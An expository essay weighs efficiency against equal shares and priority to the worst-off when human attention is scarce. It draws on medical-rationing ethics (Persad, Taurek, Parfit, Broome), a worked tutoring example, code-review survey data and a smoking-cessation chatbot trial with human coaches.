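# Efficiency versus equity in allocating scarce human feedback and oversight

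## What is scarce, and what it means to share it efficiently or equally

Automated coaches, tutors, classifiers and language models do much of their work without people, but someone still has to write to users who are stuck, label the examples a model learns from, or check decisions before they take effect. Human attention is the time people spend on these jobs. Capacity is the number of people or cases that can receive attention in a given period, and it is often smaller than the number that could benefit from it. When it is, an organisation needs an allocation policy, which is a rule for choosing who or what receives attention based on what the organisation knows about each person or case.

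Arguments about allocation policies tend to set efficiency against equity. Efficiency means allocating capacity to maximize total benefit, where a benefit is the difference human attention makes to the outcome for a given person or case. Equity is less clearly defined. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, reviewed 202 papers and found that only 27% defined it. Those definitions were based on need, contribution or equality. A help desk that answers its best customers first follows the contribution-based sense. Disputes over human attention mostly concern equality and need, which can call for opposite allocations. Equal shares means giving everyone the same amount of attention, or the same chance of it, by rota, queue or lottery. Priority to the worst-off means first serving those with the greatest need, meaning those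 who would fare worst without human attention, even if others would benefit more.

### Three jobs and too few people

Feedback to users is the most familiar of the jobs. Suppose a chatbot coaches people through giving up smoking, supported by a few human coaches who can write to only some users each week. The chatbot can take on another thousand users for little more than the price of the computing, but the coaches can't. Schools and clinics had this problem long before chatbots. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that teachers and doctors are typically far fewer than the students and patients they make decisions about. Automation widens this gap by increasing the number of people served without increasing the number of professionals.

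Developers train language models partly on preference labels, each of which records a person's judgement of which of two model outputs is better. For example, someone reads two answers to a question about a rash and picks one. A model can produce answers far faster than anyone can read them, so people never compare most of the possible pairs, and the developer has to decide which ones they should read. A model can work less well for people who are underrepresented in its training data. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which leading speech-recognition systems made twice as many errors on Black speakers as on White ones, probably because the training data held relatively little speech from Black speakers.

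Human review of what a machine decided or produced is also scarce. At software companies, for example, a programmer who wants to change a product submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads and approves before it goes in. AI tools have made pull requests much quicker to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, where management had ordered a doubling of output, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

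Code review has not sped up to match. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said that keeping up had become harder and 22% that it had become easier. Asked how often they fell short of the thorough review they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough, but the direction is clear. AI review had not obviously relieved the shortage either. Most respondents had tried it, and they reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who had not. The interviews suggest that the volume of review requests led developers to use the tools, rather than the reverse.

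One reviewer in the same study had also lost a way to decide how to allocate scrutiny. Reviewers used to check work less closely when it came from colleagues with a good record, but once an AI might have written any of it, they had to review every request as carefully as an intern's.

In open-source AI projects, human review also tended to fall as signs of automation rose, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Pull requests with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than the rest to be formally reviewed by a human other than the author. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for much of it.

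### The problem on paper

Suppose *n* people could use attention and there is capacity for *K* of them. Write *uᵢ* for person *i*'s chance of success without attention, *hᵢ* for the chance with it, and *bᵢ* = *hᵢ* − *uᵢ* for the benefit. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if person *i* receives attention and 0 if not. Efficiency is then the problem:

maximise Σ *aᵢbᵢ*, subject to Σ *aᵢ* ≤ *K*

The efficient solution is to rank everyone by benefit and serve from the top until capacity runs out or the next person would gain nothing. Liu and colleagues give a statistical version, in which the best rule under a cap on numbers is to serve everyone whose estimated benefit is above a cut-off, set so that the organisation can serve exactly that many people. Both rules assume that one person's benefit does not depend on who else receives attention, which is reasonable for private tutoring but less so for a classroom.

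Take four people who are preparing for an exam with a tutoring app. A human tutor has time for two of them.

| User | Chance without help | Chance with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

With only the app, the four students can expect 1.40 successes in total. A tutor who aims for efficiency helps A and C, who gain the most, and this raises the total to 1.75. B, the worst off, stays at 0.10, the same as without a tutor.

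| Rule | Who gets the tutor | Expected successes | B's chance | Gap between best and worst placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A and C | 1.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Equal shares, by lottery | any two, at even odds | 1.625 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Priority to the worst-off | B and D | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Extra weight on B's gain (above 1.5) | A and B | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Equal shares is a constraint that every user must have the same chance of a session, *K*/*n*, which here is one in two. The tutor may still want as many passes as possible, but the constraint leaves nothing to optimise, and a lottery yields 1.625 passes on average. B's 0.15 is also an average, because B ends up at either 0.20 or 0.10 depending on the draw. Giving each user half a session produces the same total only if half a session does half as much good as a full one, and it may well do less.

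The constraint reduces efficiency less when it applies to groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court, so that fewer people miss a hearing and face arrest for it. 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates, a ride costs $5 a mile, the budget is $10,000, and Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average. Spending to maximise appearances brings 730 extra people to court and sends about 30% of the rides to Black residents. If half the rides must go to Black residents, the city can bring at most 710 extra people to court, a little under 3% fewer. The size of this loss depends on where the simulated residents live.

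Priority to the worst-off changes the objective. In its strict form, the tutor ranks users by *uᵢ*, lowest first, and ignores *bᵢ*, so B and D get the sessions. B's chance doubles but D gains nothing, and the total is 1.50, which is worse than the lottery.

A milder form multiplies each benefit by a weight *wᵢ* that grows with need, so that the tutor maximises Σ *aᵢwᵢbᵢ*. If the other weights stay at 1 and B's rises above 1.5, B's gain of 0.10 counts for more than C's 0.15, and B takes C's place. Helping A and B brings 1.70 expected successes, 0.05 fewer than helping A and C, whereas the strict rule gives up 0.25. Above a weight of 2, B also outranks A, whose gain is 0.20. This makes no difference when the tutor has two sessions, but B would get the session if there were only one. D gains nothing from a session, so no weight, however large, would get D one.

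The answer changes again if we judge people by where they end up instead of where they start. B can reach at most 0.20, and D stays at 0.30 whatever the tutor does, so a tutor trying to raise the lowest final chances would help B and then C, for a total of 1.65. The instruction to "help the worst-off" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which of these meanings they intend.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, estimate how heavy the weights would have to be in real programmes. They use data from five randomised trials, including trials of grants to very poor households in India, job training, and small classes in Tennessee, to compare choosing people by need with choosing them by estimated benefit. Where choosing by benefit worked at all, choosing by need usually did better only if a person three-quarters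 of the way up the scale of need counted about 4.5 times as much as a person a quarter of the way up. This threshold tended to fall, sometimes a long way, as they deliberately biased the estimates of benefit. The nearest equivalent among the four users is 3.5, the weight on B's gain at which B and D together overtake A and C.

### Need is not benefit

Need and benefit should be kept separate because of cases like D, who has the second-lowest chance of passing but would gain nothing from a tutor, perhaps because the problem is a night job rather than the algebra. People still conflate the two, with some reason, since someone with a 10% chance of passing has 90 points of room to improve and someone at 60% has 40. If a session guaranteed a pass, the benefits to A, B, C and D would be 0.40, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, and choosing by efficiency would give sessions to B and D, just as choosing by need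 does.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the easy case with an umbrella. It always keeps a person dry in the rain, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. The court rides are similar because the simulation assumes that a ride always gets its passenger to the hearing, but most help is less dependable.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses a trial at the City University of New York that sent text and email reminders to randomly chosen students who had yet to renew their applications for financial aid. In the 2017 round, about 36.5% would have applied by the deadline without a reminder. The paper estimates that reminding the half of students least likely to apply would have raised this to around 38.5%, less than reminding a random half. Reminding the half with the largest estimated benefit would have raised it to 41.2%. Students with middling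 chances of applying responded best, perhaps because a text message is enough for someone who is close to applying but no use to someone who has nearly dropped out. Reminders are a weak form of help, though, and a tutor or coach might do more for students who start far behind.

Other programmes fall in between. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that sent unemployed people to compulsory job services if a model predicted they would claim benefits for a long time. The predicted length of the claim was largely unrelated to how much the services helped. In most of Sharma and Wilder's five trials, needier people gained more on average, but individual gains varied so widely at every level of need that the pattern was seldom statistically significant. The job-training trial showed no pattern.

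An organisation that serves the worst-off because it expects them to gain most is making a claim about efficiency, which it can check. It may also value helping people in great need for its own sake, even if others would benefit more. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) notes that policymakers often hold this view, which trial results cannot confirm or refute.

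### Equal attention is not equal outcomes

Without a tutor, the gap between A and B is 0.50. The lottery treats them identically but widens the gap to 0.55 on average, because the same session helps A twice as much as B. Of the rules in the table, only strict priority to the worst-off narrows the gap, partly because A gets no tutoring. The tutor cannot make the outcomes equal, since B can reach at most 0.20. Equality at that level would require lowering the other three to 0.20, which philosophers call levelling down.

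Serving groups at equal rates can even leave people in both groups worse off. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of diabetes screening, which they assume is worthwhile for patients whose risk of having the disease is above 1.5%. In their American survey data, 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients exceed that threshold. A clinic that screened the riskiest 85% of each group would test White patients with risks down to about 1%, for whom the burdens of the test outweigh the benefits, and would turn away Asian patients with risks of 2%. Screening is not scarce in this example, so the loss is due entirely to the requirement of equal rates.

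### Why nobody can look up a benefit

No real tutor could fill in the last column of the four-user table. A either has a session or doesn't, so we can observe only one of the two results and can't subtract one from the other. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. We can instead compare groups. If tutoring is assigned at random, then users similar to A who receive it differ from those who don't only by chance and by the tutoring itself, so the difference between their pass rates estimates the benefit for users like A. Athey and colleagues made this kind of comparison among students with similar ages, grades, credits and other characteristics. They used an algorithm that repeatedly splits students into groups so that the effect of a reminder differs as much as possible between groups.

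Finding out who would benefit most from a tutor takes data on a great many people. In the tutor's second session, strict priority to the worst-off requires knowing that D, at 0.30, is worse placed than C, at 0.40. Records of about 180 untutored users like each of them would put that gap two standard errors from zero, and an app may already hold such records from before it hired a tutor. Efficiency requires knowing that C's benefit of 0.15 exceeds B's of 0.10. That gap is half the size, and each benefit is itself a difference between two uncertain rates. Establishing it to the same standard takes about 1,180 users like C with a tutor and 1,180 without, and the same numbers of users like B, which makes some 4,700 people in total, compared with 360 for strict priority.

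Sharma and Wilder ran into this difficulty with real data. Choosing by estimated benefit clearly did better than choosing by need in only one of their five trials, the one on class sizes. When they gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, choosing by benefit did better in all five. That result is an upper bound, because no organisation can know the outcome before it decides, but it shows that the obstacle lies in the estimates.

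Everyday records are more plentiful than trial data but less reliable. If tutors have been choosing the keenest students, tutoring will look more effective than it is, because those students would have done well anyway. Past help also distorts estimates of need, since a student who barely passed with a tutor's help appears in the records as someone who passes. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy that always serves the same sort of person stops producing evidence about its benefits, because the data then include no comparable people who went without. Allocating some places by lottery keeps producing that evidence, so even an organisation that cares only about efficiency has a reason to do it.

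## The arguments for efficiency, for equal shares and for helping the worst-off first

Trial data can show who gains most from a tutor or coach, but not whether the largest total gain is the right aim. Doctors and ethicists have long debated that question in medicine. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get a scarce dialysis machine, considering social worth and dependants as well as health. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight principles for such choices in four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. The first three correspond to equal shares, priority to the worst-off and efficiency.

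In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) restate seven of the eight for a service in which a human coach supports people using a chatbot to prepare to quit smoking.

| Principle | Who hears from the coach | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Users picked at random | Include |
| First come, first served | Whoever has gone longest without human support | Exclude |
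| Sickest first | Whoever is least likely to succeed without the coach | Exclude |
| Youngest first | The youngest users | Include |
| Most lives saved | No version given | Include |
| Prognosis | Whoever's chance of success would rise most | Include |
| Instrumental value | Users who will be most useful to society, such as healthcare staff | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | Users who have made sacrifices, such as organ donors | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

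Persad and colleagues exclude two principles because they allocate help according to irrelevant facts. First-come, first-served favours people who hear about the service early, travel quickly and can wait without missing work or leaving children alone. Treating the sickest first ranks people only by how ill they are today, so a patient whose liver is failing slowly loses out to one in crisis, even if the slowly declining patient will later be worse off.

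Persad and colleagues regard the other principles as relevant but incomplete. A lottery gives the same chance to someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months. Counting lives does not settle whether to save one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could each live another ten. Counting years favours the 20-year-old, but ignores how many years each person has already had. Since every principle leaves out something that matters, they conclude that a just policy has to combine several.

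Their own combination, the complete lives system, gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. It also adjusts for prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery between people whose cases are about equal. They call it a framework rather than an algorithm, and it has no fixed weights, so two hospitals could both adopt it and still choose different patients. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan applied need, maximising and egalitarian principles to one hypothetical choice among four patients. They report that members of the public who discussed it in small groups seemed to support a combination of all three.

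### What changes when the help can be given again

The complete lives system is meant for life-saving treatments that stay scarce, such as hearts for transplant. Because a heart can't be divided, treating patients equally means giving them equal chances of receiving one. A coach can instead give people equal amounts of time, since time can be split and more is available the next day.

Albers and colleagues imagine a coach who can send feedback to about 60 of her 166 clients each day. If she draws names at random each morning, each client has a 36% chance of hearing from her, but after five days about 18 will still have heard nothing. If she works down a list, she reaches everyone within three days. Albers and colleagues translate first come, first served as "longest time since last human support", which in practice is a rota. It avoids most of the problems with a queue, because nobody moves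 up the list by being quick or well connected.

Repeated allocation also weakens the case against helping the sickest first. Persad and colleagues object that the rule seems to rest on the assumption that scarcity is temporary, so that doctors can save the sickest patient now and the others later. With livers, there may be no later chance to save the second patient, or saving that patient may mean depriving a third. A coach who spends Monday on the users who are struggling most can often reach the rest by Thursday. The objection still applies if she never catches up or if the others quit the app while they wait.

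Helping the worst-off first can also encourage people to exaggerate need. Some transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to get them organs sooner. Users of a coaching app could similarly overstate their lack of motivation once they notice that reporting it brings a message from a human.

### Each person's gain counts the same

The main argument for efficiency starts from impartiality. If a coach who favours none of her users can help either five of them or one to give up smoking, and each would gain equally, she has five reasons to help the five and one to help the other person. As Parfit (1978) wrote in *Innumerate Ethics*, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The same reasoning extends to gains of different sizes. Raising ten people's chances of success by 0.10 each is as good as turning one certain failure into a certain success, because both produce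 one more success on average.

The usual objection is that a total doesn't show who already has more. Persad and colleagues think it would be unjust to make a well-off person slightly better off when the same effort could slightly improve the life of someone worse off. They also object to treating a large gain for a few people as equivalent to small gains for many. Health economists count quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health. Treating appendicitis gives a few people many such years and capping teeth gives many people a little, so the two programmes can have the same total. A coach has a similar choice when an hour of her time could raise thirty users' chances by one percentage point each, or one user's by thirty points.

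Defenders of efficiency can answer part of this by counting improvements in people's lives instead of exam passes. If passing does more for a student with few other prospects than for one with many, a tutor who counts this way will already tend to favour the first student. But when two students' lives would improve by the same amount, efficiency gives no reason to prefer either, however much better off one of them is.

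The problem can also get worse over time when the scarce resource is attention. A patient leaves the waiting list after a transplant, but a student who responds well to tutoring may respond well again next week. An efficient tutor keeps choosing that student as long as their gain stays the largest. This stops only if further sessions start to help the student less, which is likely when they cover exam technique but less likely when they always cover new material.

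### Taurek's coin

The American philosopher John Taurek rejected the idea that gains to different people can be added together. In the main case in *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), someone has a limited supply of a drug. One person, David, needs all of it to survive, while five others each need only a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He would also toss a coin to choose between saving fifty people and saving one.

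Taurek has two main arguments. The first starts from the view, which most people share, that if David owned the drug he could use it to save himself, since he has no duty to die for five strangers. Taurek claims that if David may prefer his own survival, anyone else without special obligations may prefer it too, so nobody has a duty to save the five. His second argument is that losses to different people do not combine into a greater loss. If the five die, each loses a life, as David would if he died, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people can have mild headaches without anyone having a migraine. Taurek therefore compares losses one person at a time, and finds that David stands to lose as much as anyone else.

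Parfit replied to both arguments. David may save himself because he may give priority to *his own* life, but a bystander who saves David is not saving his own life. Similarly, I may perhaps save my own arm instead of a stranger's life, but that does not allow me to save a second stranger's arm while the first one dies. As for adding up suffering, Taurek accepts that fifty headaches could be worse for one person than a single migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as before, and Parfit sees no reason why spreading it over more lives should make it count for less.

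Parfit's first reply is hard to reject, because rejecting it means allowing a bystander to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, as Taurek does. The second is less decisive, since someone can agree that there is more suffering when fifty people suffer than when one does and still doubt that the total should guide us. But Taurek's position also commits him to tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a million, which few people can accept. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position, arguing that numbers count but that giving everyone an equal chance also has value, which can outweigh a small difference in numbers, such as that between a group of 1,000,000 and one of 1,000,001.

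Taurek allows an exception that is the most useful part of his paper for coaching and tutoring. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few in the south, and the only coast guard ship is halfway between them. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship is a public resource to which every islander has an equal claim, so the captain must follow a policy that they could all have accepted beforehand. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, a rule of saving the larger group gives everyone the best chance of rescue.

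The same reasoning applies to a coach employed by a public service. Suppose six users share an hour of her time each week. One of them, chosen at random each week, has a problem that would take the full hour, while the other five need twelve minutes each. Each user has an even chance of help if she tosses a coin between the one and the five, but a five-in-six chance if she always helps the five. All six would prefer the second policy out of self-interest, without adding up anyone's gains.

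This agreement depends on nobody knowing in advance who will lose. Taurek notes that if most islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know the ship will never come to them first, and they have no reason to think the policy treats them equally. One of the six users might need the full hour every week, because of a disability or because she is working in her second language. She has an even chance of getting it under the coin toss but none under the policy of helping the five. An institution that has promised everyone equal service can't justify that to her by saying the policy is good for the average user.

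Taurek suggests that the southerners could hold out for a fairer policy, a smaller contribution or some benefit elsewhere. In a similar case, Parfit thinks the five should save themselves and pay David's share of the cost. Both ideas suit a subscription app, which could charge less to users its coaches will rarely contact, but they would do little for a public school pupil, who has a claim to be taught and not just to a refund.

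### Fairness as one reason among several

In *Kamm on fairness*, the philosopher and economist John Broome (1998) agrees with Taurek that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. Unlike Taurek, he holds that we should save the five anyway, because the good of saving them outweighs the unfairness.

This position rests on a theory that Broome developed over several papers. He defines a claim as a duty owed to a particular person, as opposed to a general reason for doing good, and holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a cake should get equal slices. If the good is a kidney, one of them must get nothing, and a lottery is the next best thing because an equal chance partly makes up for the lack of an equal share. If one claim is twice as strong as the other, the lottery should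 be weighted two to one. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, had already argued that utilitarianism cannot properly explain when fairness calls for a random choice. A utilitarian can defend lotteries as quick and hard to corrupt, but on Broome's account a lottery would be fairer even without these advantages.

Some critics of the theory doubt that anyone could calculate the right weights for a lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, defends weighted lotteries against such doubts. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, thinks that Broome gives chances too much importance. For Lazenby, a fair lottery matters only when the options have equally fair outcomes, and it never makes up for a less fair outcome.

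Another objection is to Broome's view that fairness depends only on how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that, on this view, an organisation can treat people with equal claims perfectly fairly by giving none of them anything. Broome accepts this, and says that the reasons for meeting people's claims come from something other than fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, considers this a defect, since one might expect fairness itself to require that people get what they have a claim to.

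Broome's account supports sharing attention more directly than it supports lotteries, because attention can be divided. If one user's claim is twice as strong as another's, a tutor with one session a week can give the first user two sessions out of every three, so both get a share of the tutoring rather than a chance at it. A lottery is still useful when there is only one session or when a shorter session would be worthless.

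What counts as a claim depends on the institution. Subscribers who pay the same fee for access to a coach seem to have equal claims, however much each would gain from it. At a public clinic, need may make a claim stronger. If someone would respond unusually well to coaching, the clinic has a reason to coach them, but it is harder to see why it would owe them the coaching. Efficiency and fairness can therefore conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) analyses this conflict in the rationing of medical care.

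When users' claims are equal, or nearly so, the method of choosing between them also matters. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) discusses the English city of Brighton and Hove, where a lottery for school places caused a public outcry. Saunders argues that a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences such as wealth, and that a deliberately designed lottery can be better than a "natural" one that may be biased. Doctors have defended first-come, first-served intensive care as a natural lottery. An online help desk might defend answering messages in order of arrival the same way, but that order favours people who are free during office hours.

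### An argument for equal shares from ignorance

The economist Abba Lerner gave a different argument for equal shares in *The Economics of Control* (1944). He wanted to divide income so that total satisfaction was as large as possible. He argued that if each addition to a person's income adds less satisfaction than the last, and nobody can tell who gets the most satisfaction from it, an equal split gives the highest expected total.

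The proof carries over to a coach who has *T* minutes for two users. One responds strongly to coaching and gains *f*(*m*) from *m* minutes, and the other gains *g*(*m*). For both, each extra minute helps less than the one before. The coach does not know which user is which, so either arrangement is equally likely. If she gives *x* minutes to the first user and the rest to the second, the expected total is:

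½[*f*(*x*) + *g*(*T* − *x*)] + ½[*g*(*x*) + *f*(*T* − *x*)]

If *h*(*m*) = *f*(*m*) + *g*(*m*), this becomes ½[*h*(*x*) + *h*(*T* − *x*)]. Since *h* also has diminishing returns, moving a minute from the user with more time to the user with less raises the total until both have *T*/2.

Suppose the coach has an hour, and the gains are four times the square root of the minutes for the strong responder and twice the square root for the weak one. Giving each user 30 minutes produces a total gain of 32.9. If she guesses which user is the strong responder and gives that user 45 minutes and the other 15, the total is 34.6 when she is right and 28.9 when she is wrong, or 31.7 on average.

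An equal split is best only while she has no idea who responds better. If she is 60% sure that one user does, she should give that user about 34 minutes and the other 26. At 90% the best split is about 45 and 15, and if she is certain it is 48 and 12. Equal shares are therefore a good default for a new service, which has little evidence about who benefits more, but this argument for them weakens as the evidence improves. Someone who believes in equal shares for reasons of fairness would still give each user 30 minutes at 90%.

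The argument also works only if returns diminish from the first minute, and the returns to attention often don't. If the coach has to spend ten minutes reading a user's history before she can say anything helpful, dividing an hour among six users helps none of them. She would do more good by giving two or three of them longer sessions. When she can't tell who would gain most, choosing any two or three has the same expected total benefit, so she can draw lots or take turns without losing efficiency.

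### Equality, priority and levelling down

Someone who wants to help the worst-off may care about the gap between them and other people, or only about how badly they are doing. Parfit separated these ideas in *Equality and Priority* (1997). Egalitarians, in his sense, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On what he called the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

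The difference shows when an organisation can reduce a gap only by making some people worse off. In the four-user example, a tutor who aims for efficiency widens the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed students. If the tutor resigns, the gap shrinks again, but two students lose and nobody gains. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the resignation made things better in one respect. The levelling-down objection is that this is absurd, because the resignation was better for nobody.

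Egalitarians can reply that the resignation was still bad overall, since equality is only one of the things they value and students' exam results are another. This position is consistent and does not commit them to sacking tutors. But they must still accept that a change that helps nobody is good in one respect. People who give priority to the worst-off need not accept this, because they count the better-off student's loss as bad and the worst-off student gains nothing to offset it. Broome's account of fairness faces the same objection as equality, since an organisation that closes its coaching service treats all its users alike.

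Priority is therefore the stronger reason for favouring people who are doing badly when allocating attention. It supports giving their gains extra weight, but not a strict rule of serving them first even when a session would do nothing for them. Persad and colleagues criticise treating the sickest first because the rule applies even when treatment achieves little at high cost, and because some treatments, such as liver transplants, work less well on the sickest patients. They add that helping better-off people is often justifiable when those people would gain a great deal and the worst-off would gain only slightly.

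An organisation may still have reasons to contact people it expects to gain nothing. Persad and colleagues suggest a lottery could ensure that nobody is seen as beyond saving. The estimate may also be wrong, and an occasional session can test it. A tutor who learns that a student is failing because of a night job might be able to do something about the job.

The priority view leaves open how much extra weight the worst-off should get and who they are. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit imagines that many people spent yesterday in agony while one person had only minor pain. Today we can spare that one person a day of agony, or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. The one person faces the worst day, but Parfit argues that past suffering counts too. If we help the others, he will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, which is no worse than what each of them will have had if we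 help him. He is not the worst off, so priority to the worst-off is no reason to choose him.

An app that ranks users by this morning's mood or motivation makes the kind of judgement Parfit warns against. It may send the coach to someone having a bad day and pass over someone who has struggled for months but reports feeling average. Persad and colleagues similarly distinguish people who are badly off now from people who have had less over their whole lives, and give priority to the second group. A whole life is probably too long to assess when allocating a few minutes of coaching, and few users would want an app to know so much about them. A record of the past few months may be enough to distinguish a bad day from a longer struggle.

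### Help that people do not want

None of the principles reviewed by Persad and colleagues gives weight to whether a person wants the help, perhaps because patients on a transplant list have normally agreed to be there. Someone who downloads a chatbot has not necessarily agreed to hear from a human, so Albers and colleagues add respect for autonomy, a standard principle of medical ethics. They illustrate it with a client called Bob, who is struggling to prepare for quitting but has told the coach that he doesn't appreciate human feedback.

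Each of the other principles could lead the coach to write to Bob despite his objections. He is doing badly, so priority to the worst-off favours him. Efficiency may favour him too if she expects a message to help, and a rota will reach him in time. Autonomy gives her a reason to leave him alone even if he is wrong about what would help. Equal shares can allow for this if everyone gets an equal offer of time, which Bob can turn down and leave for someone else.

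Unwanted help can also do harm. Albers and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who are already highly motivated may experience human support as controlling, or as a sign that someone doubts their ability, and may lose motivation. In those cases, withholding support is both more efficient and more respectful of autonomy. The two aims conflict for people like Bob, who may gain from help he doesn't want, and for another client, Charlie, who would love to hear from the coach, though she expects the contact to distract Charlie from the programme.

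An organisation can respect autonomy by giving people a veto, which only removes those who decline. Albers and colleagues instead rank people by how much they appreciate human support. On that ranking alone, Charlie would come before someone who is less enthusiastic but would benefit more. The veto is easier to defend because respecting Bob's wishes only means not imposing support on him, while granting Charlie's takes time that other clients could use.

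Many services avoid the issue by offering human support only to people who ask for it. Most people do not ask, because they prefer to manage alone, lack time or doubt that it would be useful, so demand often stays within capacity. But some of them would have benefited, and people who are confident or used to getting help may find it easier to ask. Other services give everyone a minimum amount of support, which reaches people who would benefit but would not ask, but also puts some people off. A chatbot could offer every user human support, with an easy way to decline, so that the coach spends time only on those who accept.

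## A smoking-cessation chatbot with too few human coaches

Bob and Charlie are invented, but Albers and colleagues also ran a trial with real people to measure the effect of messages from a human coach. In February and March 2024, people who smoked or vaped every day and were at least considering quitting talked to a text chatbot called Kai in up to five sessions, a few days apart. In each session, Kai gave them one of 37 short activities to prepare them for quitting, such as listing their reasons for quitting or tracking when they smoked. In the next session, it asked how much effort they had put into the activity, on a scale from 0 to 10.

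The coaches were two master's students in psychology, who spent five to ten minutes on each message. They could read what a participant had told Kai, and they wrote back with encouragement, comments on progress and a suggestion. Recipients were picked at random. After each session but the last, every participant had a 20% chance of receiving a message, whether or not they had received one before. Of the 852 people who started, 500 finished all five sessions. The analysis covers the 679 who came back at least once and answered the main questions. They supplied 2,326 samples, each linking one session to the next, and 465 of these include a message.

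### Small effects, mostly delayed

A message made little difference to participants' effort on the next activity. Those who had just received one reported 0.08 points more effort than those who had not (95% interval −0.13 to 0.29). Average effort was 5.74, so even the top of that range is a modest gain.

The evidence for a delayed effect is clearer. Participants who had received a message at some earlier point, perhaps two sessions before, reported 0.39 points more effort (interval 0.17 to 0.62). Cohen's *d*, a standardised measure of effect size, was 0.25, which is small by the usual conventions. Albers and colleagues think a delay makes sense if human support works mainly by making people feel accountable to someone, since that feeling can outlast a single activity.

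Time alone could account for some of this. Because every session brought a new draw, the share of participants who had ever received a message should have risen from about 20% at the second session to 59% at the fifth. If people reported more effort as they got used to the programme, the increase would look like a delayed effect of the messages. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not for the session number, so it can't rule this out. The comparison of effort straight after a message avoids the problem, because the chance of a message was the same every time, and it showed almost no effect. However, some of the people without a new message had already received an earlier one, which could hide part of a lasting effect.

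There is no sign that the messages kept people in the programme. Of those who received a message after the first session, 87.26% came back for the second, against 86.09% of those who did not, a gap that chance could easily produce. Participants were paid for each session, so both groups had a reason to return, and the difference might be larger in an unpaid service. Kai also asked participants how likely they would have been to return if the programme had been unpaid, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who had received a message earlier answered 0.29 points higher, but these answers leave out everyone who had already left.

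Further messages added little, if anything. Each one raised effort by an estimated 0.14 points, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.50. Albers and colleagues point to similar findings from an online programme for panic disorder and two other mental health programmes. More human contact may not help beyond some minimum.

Even participants who never received a message reported slightly more effort than people in two earlier studies by the same group, which had no human coach (5.83 against 5.60 on the activities that all three studies used). The intervals overlap and the participants were different, so this is only weak evidence. If the difference is real, knowing that a person might write increases effort even when no message comes. That would favour lotteries, since people who lose the draw would still benefit from having had a chance, whereas users who learn that a rule will never select them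 would not.

### From the trial to an allocation policy

A coach acting on these results has to consider how a message affects later sessions as well as the next one. For example, encouragement might make someone more confident, and confident people may work harder for weeks. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding good sequences of decisions, can account for both immediate and later effects. Albers and colleagues used it to model the smokers and then look for the policy that produced the most effort over time.

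The model describes each person by a state, which can change between sessions. The state combines three answers the person gave Kai: how important preparing to quit was to them (low, medium or high), how confident they were that they could do it (low or high), and how they would view a message from a coach (low or high appreciation). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states. Albers and colleagues also considered energy, the difficulty of the activity and the session number, but kept the three features that made the most difference to expected results.

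"Low" appreciation is relative to the other participants. It means an answer at or below the median, which was 6 on a scale from −10 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). So many people in this group, unlike Bob, would have been quite pleased to get a message.

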